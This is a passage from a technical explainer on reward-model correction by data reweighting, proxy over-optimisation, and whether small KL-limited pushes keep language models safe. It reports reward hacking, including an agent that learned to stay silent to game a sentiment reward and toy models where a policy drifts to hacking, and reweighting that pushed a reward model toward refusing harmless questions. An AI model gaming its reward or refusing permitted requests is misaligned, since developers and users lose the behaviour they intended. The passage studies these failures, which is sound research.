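| C | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If the target is to raise the easy loss by 1 and lower the hard loss by 1, the solution gives A a weight of 4/3 and B a weight of 2/3, and leaves C at 1. The easy loss then changes by 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 and the hard loss by −1/3 − 2/3 = −1.

Some targets are unreachable because, for instance, if every example affected both losses equally, no set of weights could move them in opposite directions. If the effects were only nearly equal, the calculation would require very large changes in weight, based on small differences that might be sampling noise. Wang and colleagues repeat a warning from Elliott and Murfet that a good estimate of χ doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its pseudo-inverse. A small correction called ridge regularisation would help, but they did not test it.

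Wang and Murfet first tried patterning on small networks. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they sped up or delayed the formation of an induction circuit, a mechanism for continuing sequences that appeared earlier in the text. They also trained networks to classify strings of brackets, a task that two algorithms could solve perfectly on the training data. Changing the data changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm.

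### Correcting a reward model's taste for style

Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The team measured this tendency with RM-Bench, a benchmark that compares correct and incorrect answers written in plainer or richer styles. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones.

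Their main target was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, in the ratio 2 : −1 : −2. They computed a weight for each pair and retrained the reward model from Gemma. A more detailed target specified separate changes for five prompt categories. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five runs, and RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| | Original data | Main target | Detailed target |
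|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so overall accuracy barely changed. Some of the fall was inevitable, because the original model got many Easy comparisons right by preferring the richer style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on Easy and Hard. The intervention shrank the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17, removing more than half of the bias.

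It also lowered easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% in one category, harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct answer to these questions is a helpful reply and the incorrect one is a refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs received an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. More than a quarter of them had negative weights. The team implemented negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, so those pairs taught the model to prefer refusals.

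Refusals are short, so training against length also favoured refusals. After the weights of these pairs were reset to 1 and the model was retrained, Easy accuracy in the category fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons was 14.6 points. With the detailed target, Easy accuracy in the category fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

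A simpler rule that set the weights by length alone did much worse. In a single run, it raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% but cut Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy by 9.4 points. However, its weights depended on length far more strongly than the patterning weights did, and the team did not tune their strength, so a milder length rule might have come closer to patterning's results.

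### A small-change formula for a large change

The weights in this experiment made a large change to the training data. For the main target, their standard deviation was 0.56, and 5.3% were negative. To first order, the chosen strength should have lowered the Hard loss by about 2. Loss cannot go below zero, so it could fall that far only if it started at about 2 or higher, whereas a model that assigns equal rewards to both responses has a loss of only 0.69. The requested changes were also far larger than the variation in these losses among the sampled networks, so reweighting those networks could not have produced them.

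Swapping the two responses in a pair took the method further from the derivation. If the model scores the preferred response 2 units higher, the swapped pair's gradient is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as large as the gradient a negative weight would give.

Results for the detailed target show how much of the first-order prediction survived. The requested falls in Hard loss are relative sizes.

| Category | Requested fall in Hard loss | Hard accuracy before | Change in points |
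|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.5 | 29.9% | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.0 | 29.1% | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 21.4% | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1.0 | 96.9% | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 1.0 | 74.9% | +9.8 |

Accuracy rose in every category, as intended, but the size of each gain had little relation to the size of the requested change. Code had the largest requested change, but its gain was no larger than its standard error of 2.2 points. The largest gain by far was in mathematics, where the requested change was half as large. The result for code is not explained by the difference between loss and accuracy, or by the fact that accuracy on harmful requests had almost no room to rise. Under the main target, Normal accuracy fell slightly even though the target called for a lower Normal loss.

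Wang and colleagues therefore use the calculation as a source of direction and treat its success at this strength as an empirical finding. They chose the strength and the main target by trying several combinations, retraining each time and checking the results on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so neither benchmark was a fully independent test. But they made those choices on the 9B model, and the same weights also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on the 2B model and 13.6 on the 27B model, with similar falls on Easy, so the gain is unlikely to be an accident of the search. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6.

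The team estimated the susceptibilities by sampling networks close to one set of trained parameters, which has no counterpart in a model of another size. Since the weights still transfer, they must reflect features of the data that affect different Gemma models in similar ways. Reusing them also avoids estimating the susceptibilities again for each model, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors the first time.

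These results do not confirm the posterior assumption. Ordinary training follows gradients to one network and does not draw from a posterior. It may still find the solutions the posterior favours, but Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem. The sampler may also be biased at the step sizes used in practice. The covariance describes networks near the original reward model, whereas retraining started again from Gemma and could have produced a quite different network. A more direct test would compute weights for the same pairs from inner products of gradients, or from classical influence functions, and compare the retrained models. If those weights worked equally well, the experiment would support first-order reasoning about data but not the posterior specifically.

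## When the reward is a proxy: early gains and later losses

Even a corrected reward model is only a proxy. It stands in for the true reward, meaning the quality that the developer wants but can't measure for every response. The true reward attaches a number to each response, so the covariance rule treats it like any other behaviour statistic:

change in true reward ≈ β × Cov(true, proxy).

Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards across responses to one prompt, and σ the standard deviation of the true reward. For a light tilt, the square-root relation derived earlier turns this into

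gain in true reward ≈ ρσ√(2 × KL).

With ρ = 0.6, σ = 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, tilting by the proxy raises the expected true reward by 0.6 × √0.04 = 0.12. Tilting by the true reward would raise it by 0.20 at the same divergence, so tilting by the proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain.

Developers often have several imperfect proxies, and Sargood and colleagues work out how much a combination of them can raise the true reward. The ideal combination gives each response the average true reward of all responses with the same proxy scores. Suppose the true reward has a variance of 1 and the ideal combination has a variance of 0.36. A light tilt by the ideal combination then raises the average true reward by 0.36β. If a fitted combination has a mean squared distance e from the ideal one, the gain is still at least β × (0.36 − 0.6√e), apart from terms in β². When e is 0.09, this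 bound is 0.18β, and whenever e is below 0.36, a light enough tilt is guaranteed to produce some gain.

### Where the true reward turns

In the London example, suppose the true reward is 2 for a correct answer, plus 1 for warmth. Correcting plainly then earns 2, correcting warmly 3, agreeing plainly 0 and agreeing warmly 1. The original rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 3 become the proxy, which overrates agreeing warmly.

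The true reward equals 2 × (1 − agreement) + warmth, so its covariance with the proxy is 0.28 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.12. Because this covariance is positive, a light tilt toward the proxy raises the true reward, but a stronger tilt does not.

| β | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Covariance under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.700 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.711 | 0.11 |
| 0.54 | 1.70 | 1.737 | 0 |
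| 1 | 2.02 | 1.700 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.426 | −0.30 |

The true reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy under the tilted policy reaches zero. At first, the tilt mostly replaces plain responses with warm ones, and the warm correction is twice as common as the warm agreement. As β grows, the warm agreement overtakes the warm correction and the covariance becomes negative. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the same condition for a tilt that changes which prompts occur. The proxy can keep rising while the true reward stalls or falls if the proxy's covariance stays positive and the true reward's does not.

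The starting covariance isn't enough to tell whether the true reward will eventually fall. Suppose the true reward were instead 0.27 times the proxy, plus an amount that differs only between the two plain responses and averages to zero over them. If that amount is the right size, the true reward has the same variance as before and the same covariance and correlation with the proxy. But a tilt never changes the ratio between the probabilities of two responses with equal proxy rewards, so the extra amount always averages to zero and the average true reward rises at every β. In the original example, the second-order term does predict a peak, but at β = 1.03, almost twice the actual value.

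Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a reward model can have a small average error on the base policy's responses and still produce a poor policy, because tilting the base policy toward high-scoring responses amplifies the reward model's errors on them.

The turning point also depends on the method. Best-of-2 reaches a mean proxy reward of 1.70, about the same as the tilt at its peak, but its mean true reward is 1.85. With more draws, the true reward rises to 1.93 at N = 4 and drops below its starting value at N = 10.

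### The shape a downturn needs

If the true and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian, their covariance is the same at every β, so the true reward never turns. Gao and colleagues analyse a case of this kind, in which the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise. The share of any proxy gain that is real is then

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

The real share of the proxy's rise equals ρ², so with ρ = 0.6 only 36% of the rise is real, but that part keeps growing as long as the proxy does. The curves Gao and colleagues measured did turn down, so they conclude that the noise must have had a different distribution or that something besides noise contributed to the decline.

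A weaker condition also rules out a downturn. Let f(s) be the average true reward of responses with proxy score s. If f never decreases as s rises, then for any two responses drawn from a tilted policy, the one with the higher proxy score has at least as high an f. The covariance is half the average product of the differences in s and f, so it can't be negative. A downturn can therefore happen only if f falls over some range of scores. In the London example, f is 1.43, 3 and 1 at proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3.

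Normal noise can create such a fall if its spread depends on quality. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with normally distributed scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The bad answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A tilt multiplies a group's total weight by exp(β × mean + β² × variance / 2), so the odds of a good answer change by a factor of

exp(β + β²/2 − 2β²) = exp(β − 1.5β²).

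The share of good answers rises from 50% to 54% at β = 1/3, returns to 50% at β = 2/3 and falls to 38% at β = 1. It rises at first because good answers score higher on average, and falls later because most of the extreme scores belong to bad ones. Gui and colleagues prove the corresponding result for best-of-N. If the proxy's errors are normal and their spread differs between levels of true reward, then as N grows the true reward of the chosen answer approaches the level where the spread is greatest, which may be worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations where selection eventually failed, the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

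### Measured over-optimisation curves

Researchers had often seen true performance fall when a proxy was optimised too much, an effect called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

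Writing d for √KL, with fitted constants a and b, they found

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d).

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to N = 60,000.

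For small amounts of optimisation, the best-of-N formula reduces to a × √KL, which has the same form as ρσ√(2 × KL). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right in this range, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, while the first-order law gives a finite slope. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, since it did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later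 fitted the earlier paper's reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of KL and ln M. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. They prove that

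gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The KL part is the ceiling derived earlier for every method. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. About 2pM of those responses suit a given prompt, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound. Under light optimisation, KL is usually far below ln M, so the data part doesn't limit the gain. More data can still help by raising ρ.

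The test of the data part used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true rewards, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It measured the highest true reward that each proxy reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The test therefore confirms that returns diminish steeply, but it barely distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M. With noisy labels, the variance explained by √(ln M) fell to 94.7–96.3%.

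These fits concern only the height of the peak, so they don't test the KL part of the law. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results combine the effect of more comparisons with that of more varied prompts. The proxy in their proof is the expected true reward given the data, and optimising it harder never lowers the true reward on average. The theory therefore explains a plateau but not a fall, which requires errors that the theory leaves out.

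### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, the proxy can rise a great deal at a tiny divergence, and almost all of that rise can be error. The policy in the earlier example gained about 15 units at a divergence of 0.0003 nats, but if the true part of that reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the true part can't have risen by more than √0.0006, or about 0.024. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

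By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. They say that real errors probably violate the independence assumption. In the example with good and bad answers, both groups have light tails, but the true reward still falls because the spread of the error depends on quality.

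The heavy-tailed theorem proves that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, proxy reward and divergence are more likely to both grow large, possibly along with true reward. They are more worried about a cap on KL. Under a cap, a policy can raise its proxy reward by making its rare errors more extreme and offset the added divergence by giving up some quality elsewhere.

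Gui and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for best-of-N when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and the true reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. As N grows, the share of correct selections approaches 100% if the errors are normal. If the errors are heavy-tailed, as in Student's t-distribution, the share eventually returns to 50%. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the share levels off at the value produced by tilting by the true reward with β equal to one over the scale of the error. For a scale of 1, this is 73%.

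### Guarantees from correlation, and limits from geometry

A positive correlation under the base policy guarantees a gain for some policies, whatever the tails, if we measure movement by the chi-squared divergence. Let w(y) be a response's new probability divided by its base probability. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the mean of (w − 1)² under the base policy. Let P be the gain in proxy reward divided by the proxy's standard deviation. The true reward, in units of its own standard deviation, is ρ times the standardised proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder can fall, which gives

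gain in true reward / σ ≥ ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²).

The right side is positive whenever P exceeds √(1 − ρ²) × √χ². With ρ = 0.6 and χ² = 0.04, the threshold is 0.16. A policy with P = 0.19 must raise the true reward by at least 0.064σ, while one with P = 0.15 might lower it. For a light tilt, P nearly equals √χ² and χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the bound reduces to the first-order gain of ρσ√(2 × KL).

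This result needs only finite variances and a finite chi-squared divergence, and it doesn't conflict with catastrophic Goodhart. The bound guarantees nothing for the policy that gained 15 units at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, because that policy raised the probability of a very rare event from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which makes its chi-squared divergence about 100 million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025) also starts from the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. For an agent that takes many actions in a row, it also matters what the penalty measures. Kwa and colleagues recount that Laidlaw's team showed that a KL penalty on the agent's choice of actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalising changes in how often it visits each state instead. If one action leads irreversibly to a bad state, raising its probability from 0.1% to 1% per step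 adds only 0.014 nats of KL divergence at each step, but raises the chance of reaching that state within 100 steps from 10% to 63%.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) give a geometric account for such agents in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which Aouad and colleagues summarise. An agent's occupancy is the share of time it spends on each action in each state. Expected reward is a linear function of occupancy, and the achievable occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. True and proxy rewards can rise together until the agent reaches a face on which they conflict.

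Suppose a robot divides its time between floors, shelves and standing idle. The proxy reward is 3 for floors and 2 for shelves, while the true reward is 1 for floors and 2 for shelves. The robot starts with 20% of its time on floors and 20% on shelves, for a true reward of 0.6. Steepest ascent on the proxy takes it to 56% floors and 44% shelves, where the true reward is 1.44. No idle time remains, so the robot can raise the proxy further only by moving time from shelves to floors. When it spends all its time on floors, the proxy has risen from 2.56 to 3 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

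This failure occurs without random error, a heavy tail or an unbounded reward. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but a bound would not have prevented the robot's failure. A tilt never reduces a probability to zero, so it never reaches a face, but it can approach one, as in the London example when the plain responses become rare.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

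If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, then

Cov(true, proxy) = Var(true) + Cov(true, error).

An error that is uncorrelated with the true reward therefore doesn't change the first-order gain at a given β, although it adds divergence. At a given divergence, adding error to the true reward can't produce a better policy, because tilting by the true reward already gives the best one. Gradient training is different because it favours responses that are already common.

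Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse training on a single prompt, with exact gradients and a softmax policy whose scores are linear in fixed features. They find that wrongly giving a response a reward below the policy's initial average usually does little harm, because training makes that response less likely anyway. The exception is a response that deserved the highest reward.

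Errors on very unlikely responses also matter little, because each response's contribution to the gradient is weighted by its probability. But the proof covers only a limited amount of training. For features of length 1, a reward error of 1 and one unit of training time, the affected responses must have a combined probability below about one in a million to keep the policy within 1% of its error-free course. This limit shrinks exponentially as training continues.

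Some proxy errors help by steering training away from mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has probability 0.01 and a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has probability 0.3 and a reward of 0.8, and a bad one has probability 0.69 and a reward of −1. A gradient step on the true reward raises the mediocre response's score 26 times as much as the best one's. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response has an above-average reward, so only its score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

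The helpful error looks harmful at first, though, because in this example optimising the erroneous proxy initially raises the true reward about 85 times more slowly than optimising the true reward itself. A developer who compared the two rewards by their early progress would choose the true reward, which leads to a long stall.

The team saw a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting rules at once. If one rule was much easier than the other, giving the model half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it satisfied both could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The team also modified the standard accuracy score for reward models to ignore ranking mistakes if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The modified score usually predicted training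 results better, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

### Predicting when best-of-N starts to hurt

Gui and colleagues, in October 2026, addressed the practical question of how many draws a developer can safely use. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile u. They show that going from N draws to N + 1 changes the mean true reward by

∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra draw changes which response is selected only if it beats the best one so far. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the N earlier draws all lie below quantile u and the new one above it. It peaks at u = N/(N + 1), which is the median for the second draw and the 97th percentile for the 33rd. Early gains therefore depend mostly on the middle of the proxy's distribution, and later gains on its top. If two proxies differ only in the quality of their top 0.1% of responses, their success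 rates differ by at most 0.2 percentage points at N = 2 and 63 points at N = 1,000.

The researchers tested a forecast on public data with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. For each combination of model and task, they used half of the data to check whether responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. If so, they chose a limit on N from that half and tested it on the other half. This warning sign appeared in 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a set of programming tasks. In those six, the limit raised the rate of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points compared with best-of-32.

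One of the six reward models improved results at N = 2, but by N = 32 they had fallen 5.9 points from that peak. Three others, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, made results worse from N = 2 onward. The roughly normal scores that Kwa and colleagues found for a Starling model of the same size are therefore weak reassurance, because the tail can be light whichever responses are in it.

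Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the check on top scores at predicting where a limit would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.983 and ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. A limit clearly helped in only 9 of the 130 tests, so the evidence for either predictor rests on few cases. A measure based only on the spread of the scores, without correctness labels, did worse than chance.

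A small set of trusted labels can also determine the strength of a tilt. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) paired a model that answers multiple-choice science questions with artificial proxies of varying accuracy, and used 200 labelled questions to choose β. Once the proxy's accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best non-negative β was zero. Below that level, a negative β improved the answers, because a proxy that is wrong more often than chance covaries negatively with the truth.

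## Does a small push keep a system safe?

Trusted labels can show a developer how hard to push, but only for harms that someone has labelled. For other harms, a developer may hope that a light push is safe simply because it hardly changes the system. That argument has four premises:

1. The base policy behaves acceptably.
2. A small KL divergence from the base policy means a small total change in behaviour.
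3. A small total change in behaviour adds little harm.
4. Small pushes stay small when a developer repeats them.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defended an early version of this idea with her "quantilizers", announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the best. Taylor illustrates the danger of maximising with a system told to make money on the stock market, since nothing in that goal rules out causing a crash. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) examines when the method protects against failures the reward doesn't account for. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) is a later post on the subject, listed in GreaterWrong's index *Mild Optimization*.

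Developers of language models rely on a related idea when they use a KL penalty in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues say its main purpose is to keep the policy close to the responses the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's errors are hopefully small.

### An acceptable starting point

Carey supports the first premise by arguing that people may forget to account for some failures when they design a reward, but shouldn't often commit those failures themselves. A policy that stays close to what people do would then rarely commit them either. But a language model's base policy only imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to that policy doesn't guarantee staying close to what people do.

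Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 5% because its data don't rule it out. The divergence of the people from the model is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, so the model imitates them well by the usual measure. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

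Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised Bayesian imitator. After any unprecedented event, some policy can earn nearly the maximum reward at a limited total divergence from the imitator. The limit depends on the lengths of short programs that describe the reward, the event and a target value. More human data barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. However, 100 bits of program length equal about 69 nats, so the theorem gives reason to worry about large total budgets, not about a single push of 0.1 nats.

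The experiment used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better in about 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat agents.

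A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a base probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. The researchers doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations consists of repeated silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its divergence from Mixtral suggested. Spread over a 256-token conversation, 10 nats is only 0.04 nats per token, so the researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

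Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the people it imitates. If one such model gives an action 4% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. Its probabilities can therefore add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the chance that it asks for help. With high probability, limiting how far a system diverges from this imitator also limits how far it diverges from the people, but nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model.

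### From KL divergence to total change

Pinsker's inequality supports the second premise. For any event A,

|π(A) − π0(A)| ≤ √(KL(π ‖ π0) / 2).

To prove the inequality, we group responses by whether A occurs. Grouping can't increase the divergence, so we need only consider the probability of A before the push, p, and after it, p′. We then subtract 2(p′ − p)² from the grouped divergence. The difference and its first derivative in p′ are both zero at p′ = p. Its second derivative is 1/(p′(1 − p′)) − 4, which is never negative because p′(1 − p′) is at most 1/4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(p′ − p)², which rearranges to the inequality.

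At 0.1 nats, the bound is √0.05, or about 0.22, so no event's probability can change by more than about 22 percentage points, whatever the reward or training method. For common events the bound is nearly exact, since 0.1 nats can raise an event's probability from 50% to 72%. From 2 nats upward the bound rules nothing out, because it allows a change of 100 percentage points.

The premise is therefore true for each prompt whose own divergence is small. But developers usually average the divergence over prompts, and an average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and no change on the rest. Behaviour could change completely on the prompts with 10 nats.

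### Why a small total change can add much harm

A shift of one percentage point is negligible for an event that happens half the time, but it makes a one-in-a-million catastrophe about 10,000 times more likely. The exact formula for the divergence between two probabilities of an event gives the highest catastrophe rate that 0.1 nats permits. Kwa and colleagues use this formula for a policy that occasionally switches to one chosen output.

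| Base rate | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 8% | 8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 230 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 12,000 times |

Rarity offers little protection because raising a rare event to a rate α requires a KL divergence of only about α times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the rate increases. If the event starts out a hundred times rarer, that logarithm grows by only 4.6. To keep the one-in-a-million event below ten in a million, a developer relying on KL alone would need a limit of 0.000014 nats, about 7,000 times stricter than a limit of 0.1 nats.

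Limiting the total change directly would be worse. If the only rule were that no event's probability may shift by more than 22 percentage points, the one-in-a-million event could rise to 22%. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the policy that maximises the reward raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for that reward. This is dangerous if the reward is wrong, even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

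These are worst cases. A push of 0.1 nats raises the event's rate to 1.2% only if all of it goes toward making that event more likely, and few rewards target a catastrophe. If the reward has the same distribution whether or not the event occurs, tilting toward the reward doesn't change the event's rate.

Suppose instead that rewards are normally distributed and a tilt uses 0.1 nats, so β times the reward's standard deviation is 0.45. An event whose reward is three standard deviations above the mean becomes about 3.5 times as common. At the same β, an event would need a reward about 21 standard deviations above the mean to reach a probability of 1.2%.

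The reply is convincing for harms unrelated to the reward, provided the push is a tilt. But in a trained network, spillover can also make unrewarded behaviours more likely. The reply is weakest for reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted, because a hack is by definition an event that the reward favours against the developer's intention. The teacher's silence in Cohen and colleagues' experiment was such an event.

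### Repeated pushes

Resetting the reference policy after every push removes the limit on total movement. Suppose each push can move the policy up to 0.1 nats from its current state, and raises the probability of the one-in-a-million event as much as that limit allows. Over five pushes, the event's rate rises to 1.2%, 8.7%, 24%, 44% and then 66%. If the reference stayed fixed at the base policy, with a total limit of 0.5 nats, the rate could reach only 5.1%.

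Repetition can also reduce the variety of a system's behaviour without any error in the reward. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a toy model of reinforcement learning that has three possible actions, two of which earn the same highest reward. Each action has its own score, so, as before, ordinary gradient steps favour actions that are already common. If the two best actions have probabilities a and b, and their reward is A above the current average, then

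rate of change of ln(a/b) = A × (a − b).

Whichever of the two best actions starts out more likely therefore keeps increasing its lead, as long as some worse action remains. If the two start at 30% and 20%, the remaining 50% goes to an action with no reward. The ratio between the best two rises from 1.5 to about 2.25 by the time the unrewarded action has fallen to 10%, and to about 4.8 by the time it has fallen to 1%. A tilt would have kept the ratio at 1.5.

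When the two best actions start out equal and training uses a few samples at a time, chance decides which one gets ahead, as in Fan and colleagues' classifier. The same process can act on differences that don't affect the reward. In another version of the model, two internal motives produce equally good answers during training but lead to different behaviour in new situations. The motive that is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training results don't show which one it was.

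Geodesic also models a task where an honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always works. The policy starts out making honest attempts 10% of the time, hacking 0.1% of the time, and failing otherwise. At first, an exact gradient step raises the honest action's score 78 times as much as the hack's, so early training looks reassuring. Once honest attempts dominate, the hack's higher reward starts to favour it, and with enough steps the policy mostly hacks. With random sampling, some runs learn the hack much earlier.

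The group cautions that toy models don't prove language models behave this way. The calculation is still a counterexample to the fourth premise, because every step is small and the first few favour honesty.

A strategy that was practically absent at the start can also become common through exploration. Suppose a strategy requires ten unusual choices in a row, each with a base probability of 10%. The sequence then occurs once in ten billion responses, too rarely to appear in any realistic sample. If training rewards the individual choices for unrelated reasons and raises each to 50%, the sequence occurs about once in a thousand responses. Training can then sample and reward it directly. A covariance measured on the base policy's responses would not have predicted this.

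### Measuring again during training

A developer can respond by measuring the covariances again as training proceeds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how long such measurements stay useful. They edited a reward model to change how much it favoured features such as headers and lists, then continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Before each run, they used covariances to forecast how the edit would change the gap between the proxy reward and a more trusted reward, the average score from two stronger reward models.

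Over steps 20 to 30, the forecasts ranked six edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best tended to be the worst. A short trial run would have misled the developer in the same way. Forecasts for formatting and length still had the right direction by then. With any of three other reward models, all trained on more data, the ranking didn't reverse. How long the forecasts stay reliable therefore depends on the change in reward as well as the number of steps.

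In a separate test that lowered the reward for formatting, the researchers recomputed some covariances at step 400. The incentive had roughly doubled under one KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. They recommend tracking the KL divergence and recomputing covariances at checkpoints.

Measuring common behaviours takes a moderate number of responses. Their measurements used 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, or 3,200 in total, about as many as six training steps generated. Measuring at every update takes far more. In the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, each Price estimate used 2,048 responses, compared with 128 for the training update.

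Repeated measurement is hardly feasible for rare harms. If an event occurs once in a million responses on average, it takes about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' setup, generating that many would take nearly 6,000 training steps. Someone also has to think of the harm before they can measure it.

### The KL penalty as a safeguard

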